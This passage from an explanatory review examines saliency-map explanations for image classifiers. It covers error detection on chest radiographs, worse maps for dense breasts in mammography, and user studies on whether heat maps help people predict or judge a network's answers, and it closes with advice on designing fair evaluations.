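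Much of this reversal probably comes from the mix of diseases. The evidence for some findings is confined to a small area of the image, while for others it isn't, and each hospital had its own mix of findings and errors. When Chapagai and colleagues looked at one finding at a time, DenseNet-121's map beat guessing in 3 of 20 combinations of finding and site, while the margin did so in 14. The NIH labels also came from written reports and contain errors, so some of the NIH flags counted as wrong may be correct.

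The map was more informative about diseases that the network had missed, but in the opposite direction: a negative answer with a concentrated map was more likely to be a missed case, probably because the network had detected evidence that fell just short of the threshold. The margin already captures most of this information. Refitting with local labels still gave gains of 0.024 to 0.052 for missed findings in three of the four combinations of network and new site, so the maps could be of some use for finding missed cases at a hospital with enough labelled cases.

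These results concern one summary of a saliency map, how concentrated the highlight is on the chest. This measure shows whether the highlight is in the chest, but not whether it is on the right part of the lung. A radiologist who sees a highlight on healthy tissue may learn something the measure does not capture, and the study did not include any radiologists reading the maps. The results are strong evidence against relying on an automatic check that the highlight falls in the right part of the body, and against being reassured when it does.

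### The map may be worse for some patients

The image also affects whether a highlight lands on the disease. Dense breast tissue looks white on a mammogram, as many tumours do, so it can hide them. In *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, Jaheen (2026) compared heat maps for 632 mammograms of dense breasts and 713 of less dense ones, all with a malignant lesion that a radiologist had outlined. The maps came from Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion, applied to three convolutional networks.

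Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on or within 5 millimetres of the lesion in 58% of the less dense breasts but 44% of the dense ones. Lesions in dense breasts were not harder to hit by chance, since a random point would have hit them slightly more often. A second measure divided the average map value per pixel in the lesion by the average in the rest of the breast. This ratio was about 45% lower in dense breasts, a difference of −0.86 bits (one bit is a factor of two).

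The two groups had different proportions of each lesion type, however. Calcifications, which are clusters of tiny calcium specks, made up 58.7% of the lesions in dense breasts and 31.8% in the others. They scored 1.81 bits lower than solid lumps. The difference in proportions would produce a gap of about 0.27 × 1.81 = 0.49 bits even if density had no effect. Jaheen therefore adjusted for the type and size of the lesion and several other factors, first assuming that these factors affect all three methods equally and then letting the effects differ between methods.

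| Method | Gap before adjustment (bits) | Adjusted, same effects for all methods | Adjusted, separate effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −0.86 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.62 | +0.10 | −0.19 |
| Occlusion | −1.27 | −0.56 | −0.24 |

With equal effects, only occlusion had a statistically significant gap, and most of it came from one of the three networks. With separate effects, no gap was significant. But adjusting for lesion type may remove part of the effect of density itself, because dense tissue may hide lumps, so that radiologists find mainly calcifications there. Adjusting only for breast size, camera angle and signs of the scanner left Grad-CAM with a gap of −0.51 bits. Whichever adjustment is right, patients with dense breasts received worse maps, and only the reason is in dispute.

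Jaheen's controls help to separate the effects of the image, the classifier and the explanation method. The first control is a map that marks small bright spots that stand out from their surroundings, without using a classifier. It scored 0.44 bits lower in dense breasts, so part of the problem comes from the images. The three explanation methods had larger gaps before adjustment, but only occlusion's excess over the control's gap remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

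For the second control, Jaheen replaced the networks' learned weights with random ones. The gap disappeared for Grad-CAM, and for integrated gradients on the one network where Jaheen tested it. The gap therefore depends at least partly on what the networks learned, not just on the formulas.

A further test replaced the lesion with surrounding tissue and compared the drop in the score with the drop from replacing similar areas elsewhere. The networks relied less on the lesion in dense breasts and were less accurate there. Some maps that missed the cancer were therefore probably faithful, because the network did not rely much on it. A doctor who blamed the heat map in such a case would overlook a weakness in the classifier.

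All the images came from one collection of scanned film, and each contained a lesion that a radiologist had found. The audit therefore did not cover cancers that dense tissue hides completely, which matter most in screening. It measured which areas the maps highlighted in malignant images, but did not test whether the maps could flag the networks' errors.

### From radiographs to other images

The chest result depends partly on anatomy. Nearly everything relevant on a chest radiograph is inside the chest, so right and wrong answers can easily have similar maps. Photographs are less uniform. If a classifier calls a wolf a husky because of the background, the map may fall outside the animal, and checking whether it does could catch errors that the chest check would miss. Neither medical study tested such a case, so neither shows that highlights are useless for flagging errors in photographs.

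Without a test, there is reason to doubt that the location of a highlight shows whether a prediction is correct. A classifier that mistakes one breed of dog for another will usually rely on evidence from the dog, so the highlight will look as sensible as it does for a correct answer. Where backgrounds matter, a highlight on the grass can accompany a correct prediction as easily as a wrong one. The relation between highlights and correctness may also change with where the images come from, as it did between the NIH and Hanoi.

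### The comparison to run before deployment

Anyone who wants to use highlights as a warning can test them against confidence on their own images.

1. **Collect labelled images from the place where the classifier will work.** They need to include enough mistakes. With as few as 20 correct and 20 wrong flags, Chapagai and colleagues' estimates for single findings were usually too uncertain to be useful. The 480 flags at Stanford were enough to measure the effect of adding the map to within about 0.013.

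2. **Decide in advance how to score a map.** For photographs this could be the share of the map that falls on the object, as outlined by a separate program. Trying many scores and reporting the best one will make the map look more useful than it is.

3. **Build two error detectors on one half of the images.** The first uses confidence alone, such as the margin or the probability of the predicted class. The second uses confidence and the map's score. All the images of one patient, or of one scene, should go into the same half.

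4. **Compare the detectors on the other half.** Report the difference between them with a confidence interval, and also the error rate among the half of the predictions that each detector trusts most. Comparing the map with guessing is not enough, because in Hanoi it beat guessing and still made the combined detector worse.

5. **Repeat the comparison for each important group and each new site.** A map score that helps on average may fail for small objects or dense breasts. A detector from one site should face labelled images from the next before anyone relies on it there.

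If the map adds nothing measurable, the labelled images can still be used to choose a better threshold for the classifier. With the threshold from the NIH, DenseNet-121 detected 42% of the cases of fluid in the lungs at the NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford. It still ranked Stanford radiographs with the condition well above those without it, so a threshold chosen on local images could have recovered many of the missed cases.

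## Showing highlights to people

A person might still learn something about a classifier from a saliency map that adds nothing to an automatic error detector. Researchers test this by giving people a task, usually predicting the classifier's output, and counting the right answers. Maps have helped people notice what a classifier relies on but have rarely helped them much in predicting its answers on particular photographs.

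### The best metrics and the most useful map

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared Grad-CAM, LIME and guided backpropagation in a study of 166 graduates in information and communication technology. Each participant saw maps from only one method. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, they looked at three photographs with maps that explained a ResNet50. They then estimated the percentage of the class that the network classifies correctly and predicted which of six more photographs it would get right. Afterwards they rated their trust and satisfaction. The researchers also scored the maps on seven mathematical metrics, including deletion, insertion and stability.

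| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the estimated accuracy, in percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Trust in the maps (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Metrics on which the method was best | 2 | 4 | 1 |

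Guided backpropagation had the best metrics, but Grad-CAM helped users most. Users shown Grad-CAM maps estimated accuracy significantly better than those shown guided backpropagation or LIME, but their lead on single photographs was significant only over the LIME group. Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups, so these ratings could not be used to tell which map was more useful. Before the study, the team had predicted that guided backpropagation would lead to the highest ratings and the best user performance.

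Grad-CAM's advantage is small, and the display may explain part of it. Its colours lay over the visible photograph, whereas LIME's background was faint and guided backpropagation had none. (Every group also saw the original directly above the map.)

The study had no group without maps, so it can rank the three methods but can't show whether any of them helped. ResNet50 classifies about three quarters of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly, so if the six photographs were typical, someone who ignored the maps and always answered "correct" would have been right about three quarters of the time.

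Kares and colleagues also checked whether people made better estimates for the classes whose maps scored well. For some metrics, higher scores went with worse estimates. With Grad-CAM and LIME, for instance, people made worse estimates for classes with more stable maps. This is weak evidence against the metrics, though, because there were only 12 classes. The analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between classes, so one or two unusual classes could produce such a pattern.

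### Small gains over no map

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) included a group who saw no maps. Its 64 participants, all with a technical background, predicted whether a VGG16 would detect the cat or horse in each of 14 photographs. Before each answer, they studied 12 similar training photographs with the network's results, which included misses and false alarms. Half also saw LRP heat maps for these examples, but nobody saw a map for the photograph they were asked about.

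People shown saliency maps answered correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people who weren't. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and over 14 photographs it is less than one extra correct answer per person. Showing the network's class scores made no significant difference.

Across all groups, participants were right about 79.4% of the photographs in which the network correctly found the animal, 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses. They expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in 42.9%, because the researchers had deliberately included many photographs that it got wrong.

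The maps had a larger effect on what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the network used. Among those who saw maps, 83.9% of the listed features were things a map can highlight, such as ears and legs, compared with 54.6% among those who didn't. People without maps more often mentioned the background or the colours. It isn't clear that the maps' effect is an improvement, because the network's answer may also depend on contrast or lighting, which a heat map can't highlight.

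In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) recruited 43 people with machine learning experience for two tasks. In the model selection task, participants judged which of two networks was more likely to classify a photograph correctly. One network had learned to detect buses and trains, while the other had learned from photographs in which cars, vans and trucks were labelled as buses and trains. In the counterfactual task, participants predicted whether blurring part of a photograph would change a network's classification.

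Some participants saw maps only on 32 practice examples, and others saw them on the test questions too. The team used SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps, and also drew an artificial "oracle" map designed to give strong hints about the right answer.

| Maps | Model selection | Effect of blurring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, practice only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad, practice and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
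| Grad-CAM, practice only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Grad-CAM, practice and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, practice only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Oracle, practice and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

After correction for the number of comparisons, no group differed significantly from the one without maps. But the 43 participants were split among seven groups, and each percentage is uncertain by about 10 points either way. A gain of the size that Alqaraawi and colleagues found would have been too small to detect. The lack of a significant difference, even for the oracle, is therefore only weak evidence that people can't use heat maps.

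In the blurring task, the network's prediction never changed for a photograph in which it had found no bus or train. In their written answers, 83.3% of participants without maps described this simple pattern, compared with 12.5% of those who saw SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. The maps may have drawn participants' attention to the details of each picture. Im and colleagues write that explanations helped users describe the models more accurately, but their figures support this only for the oracle in model selection.

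### When a map makes a wrong answer convincing

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) reports 19 online studies with 50 participants each. In one task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the other, they chose the correct class from four options, each shown with its own map. The studies hid the class names so that people had to rely on the maps. The table gives the results for Grad-CAM on bird photographs and on ImageNet.

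| | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Judged a correct prediction to be correct | 72.4% | 70.8% |
| Judged a wrong prediction to be correct | 67.2% | 55.2% |
| Chose the right class out of four when the network was right | 71.2% | 51.2% |
| Chose the right class out of four when the network was wrong | 26.4% | 30.0% |

People believed most of the wrong predictions, which the team attributes to confirmation bias. However, nobody judged the same predictions without a map, so these figures can't show that the maps caused the trust. Participants may simply tend to accept a computer's answers. The table does show that the maps gave them little help in telling correct predictions from wrong ones. On birds, people accepted correct predictions only 5 percentage points more often than wrong ones.

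The researchers also asked participants which of the four classes the network had chosen. When the network misclassified a bird, participants identified its choice 53.6% of the time but the true class only 26.4% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The maps therefore helped participants work out the network's answer but gave them almost no help in judging whether it was right.

Studies with a no-map group provide better evidence that maps can cause over-trust. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and found several in which maps made people agree with the classifier more often without making them more accurate. In one, people with maps agreed more with the classifier's unconfident predictions and less with its confident ones. In a medical study, maps helped doctors when a disease was present but led them to diagnose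 disease in normal images. In another study, even well-placed highlights led people to agree with the classifier whether or not it was right.

### Recognising an object from the highlighted parts

In some studies that favour saliency maps, researchers hide everything except the highlighted pixels and ask people what they see. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues showed 24 participants a label such as "lighthouse" and 5% of a photograph, and asked whether the two matched. They chose the visible part using Grad-CAM, XRAI (which adds up integrated gradients over whole regions), or other people's eye movements or drawn outlines. Wrong labels always named a similar class, so a lighthouse might be labelled "windmill". The table gives the error rates.

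| Source of the visible 5% | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye movements | 4.0% | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Drawn outlines | 4.2% | 9.0% | 10.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 6.0% | 15.0% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 16.2% | 19.4% |

For indoor scenes, the parts of the image Grad-CAM selected were as useful as those selected by people, often because they included the dishes on a dining table. Grad-CAM did much worse for objects because it tended to show the bottom of a lighthouse or windmill and hide the top. XRAI did better on objects than on indoor scenes, so testing only one kind of picture would have made one method look better overall.

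In *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* (2023), Dawoud, Samek and colleagues gradually uncovered photographs, starting with the pixels that each method ranked highest. Seventy-six people registered and played 3,836 rounds, with a minute to name the object in each. They succeeded in 84% of rounds with LRP, 75% with occlusion, 81% with maps made by people, and 88% with a network that compares image parts with learned examples, although this method also revealed more of the picture.

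The methods clearly found parts that let a person recognise the object. Dawoud and colleagues conclude that the methods give people a nearly equivalent depth of understanding, but the game measured recognition of the object, not understanding of the classifier. A faithful map of the horse classifier that relied on a source tag would highlight the tag and so do terribly in the game. The team acknowledges that showing only the top 10 to 15% of pixels may hide such shortcuts. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) also tests recognition, by asking people to name an object from a heat map and a masked photograph, but it does prevent methods from gaining an advantage by revealing more of the picture.

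### Why the results differ

Of the 68 studies in Müller's review, 47 compared showing people a saliency map with showing them no explanation. About 55% of these 47 reported some benefit, 70% reported at least one result with no effect, and 30% reported some harm. The percentages add up to more than 100% because a study can report more than one of these outcomes. They don't show how large the effects were, and only about half of all 68 studies reported any statistical analysis.

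Much of the variation comes from the task. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) asked 1,150 people to predict a network's answers in three settings, and found that the usefulness of the maps varied widely between them. According to Müller's summary, maps helped when the network had a bias to discover and when it had learned to distinguish two similar kinds of leaf, but they didn't help people understand why it confused two similar species of fox. A map shows where the evidence is, which is enough to expose a classifier that relies on the background, but two foxes may differ in a detail within the same highlighted face, and the map doesn't show which detail matters.

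How much a map helps also depends on whether people already know the answer. Anyone can see that a photograph shows a dog, so a map can hardly help them name it. They may need help naming the breed, but then they can't tell when the classifier is wrong. Müller found that in tasks about the image, maps helped only when the classifier was right. In tasks about the classifier, maps usually helped more when it was wrong, because they could reveal that it had failed on a picture that people find easy.

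The comparison group can also change the conclusion. *HIVE* compared people with chance, because a group with neither maps nor class names would have had no basis for choosing among four classes. Chance is easier to beat than people who see the photograph and the prediction. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, found that people who used maps to identify dog breeds did worse than the network alone. But people can lower a good network's accuracy by overruling it, with or without a map. According to Müller, the maps made no difference overall compared with showing people no map, and did harm only on dog photographs altered to fool the network. Nguyen and colleagues also found that maps were no more effective than similar training photographs, and Müller reports that people classified images less well with the maps than with such photographs.

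Finally, studies of trust and studies of ability measure different things. Bhusal and colleagues collected only ratings and preferences for their smoothed maps, which can't show whether the maps helped anyone predict the network's output. In *HIVE*, participants rated their own understanding as fair to good, then lowered the rating after seeing their scores. They still would choose a network without explanations only if it was 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate than one with them. Ratings aren't always misleading, though. When Müller and colleagues asked 32 people how well each visible patch showed its class, the ratings largely matched the error rates, probably because both concerned the same thing.

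### How people read superpixel rules

There is very little evidence about rule-based highlights of images. Müller's review excluded rule-based explanations, and the user study in the Anchors paper marked words and table entries instead of superpixels. The closest tests are of structured attention graphs, which helped people predict the effect of covering parts of the same photograph.

LIME's display looks much like an anchor, with some patches visible and the rest faded. The LIME group made the most errors in the study by Kares and colleagues, which is a reason for caution about the format, although LIME's patches mean something different from an anchor's. The experiments with 5% of a photograph also used displays that resemble an anchor's. They show that people can often name an object from a few patches, but not that people can predict when the classifier will keep its label.

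Some basic questions about how people read these explanations remain untested. A viewer might take "these patches are enough" to mean "these patches are necessary", or read a precision of 0.97 as the classifier's accuracy on real photographs. They might also take a coverage of 0.25 to mean that the rule applies to a quarter of all dog pictures. Researchers could test for these misreadings by showing people an anchor and asking whether the classifier would give the same label with the anchor hidden, with everything else hidden, and on a new photograph of the same animal.

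### Designing a fair test

A fair test asks participants to make the decision that the highlight is meant to improve, such as whether to accept a prediction or which of two networks to deploy, before they rate anything. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people looked at heat maps of photographs with at least two objects and said which object the model was focusing on. They then learned the answer and rated the map. Asking for the decision first is sensible, but a rating given after the answer is partly hindsight. The right answer was the object that the researchers had asked the method to show, so the task tests how clearly a map points to an object, not whether it is faithful.

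A study of whether highlights help people should include a control group that sees the same photographs and predictions without highlights. If real users would see the classifier's confidence, both groups should see it. A further group can get a placebo, such as an edge detector's output or a map from another photograph. A benefit that also appears with the placebo doesn't come from the map's information about the classifier. In one study in Müller's review, people guessed ages from faces equally well with real maps and with distorted ones.

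The test needs plenty of wrong predictions. Suppose people judge 50 correct and 50 wrong predictions.

| | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without maps | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| With maps | 42 | 32 | 60 |

The maps made people more willing to accept predictions but no better at telling correct ones from wrong ones. If the test had used only correct predictions, the maps would have seemed to raise performance from 70% to 84%. A report should therefore give the acceptance rates for correct and wrong predictions separately.

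Where a study should show saliency maps depends on what it asks people to do. If people have to predict the classifier's answer, a map on the test image can reveal that answer. Im and colleagues describe an extreme case, a bird detector whose map always marks the top half of the image when it detects a bird and the bottom half when it doesn't. People could learn this pattern and score perfectly without understanding anything about the detector, so such a test should show maps only on the practice examples. If people have to accept or reject an answer they can already see, the map should appear beside the answer, as it would in use.

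The groups also have to be large enough. In the study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, individual scores had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. With that much variation, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points requires about 76 people per group, and the study had only 32 with maps and 32 without. Studies with laypeople can be inexpensive. The *HIVE* team paid $70 for a Grad-CAM study with 50 participants, at $12 an hour. Testing radiologists would cost far more, but laypeople's answers about birds are a poor substitute if radiologists will use the maps.
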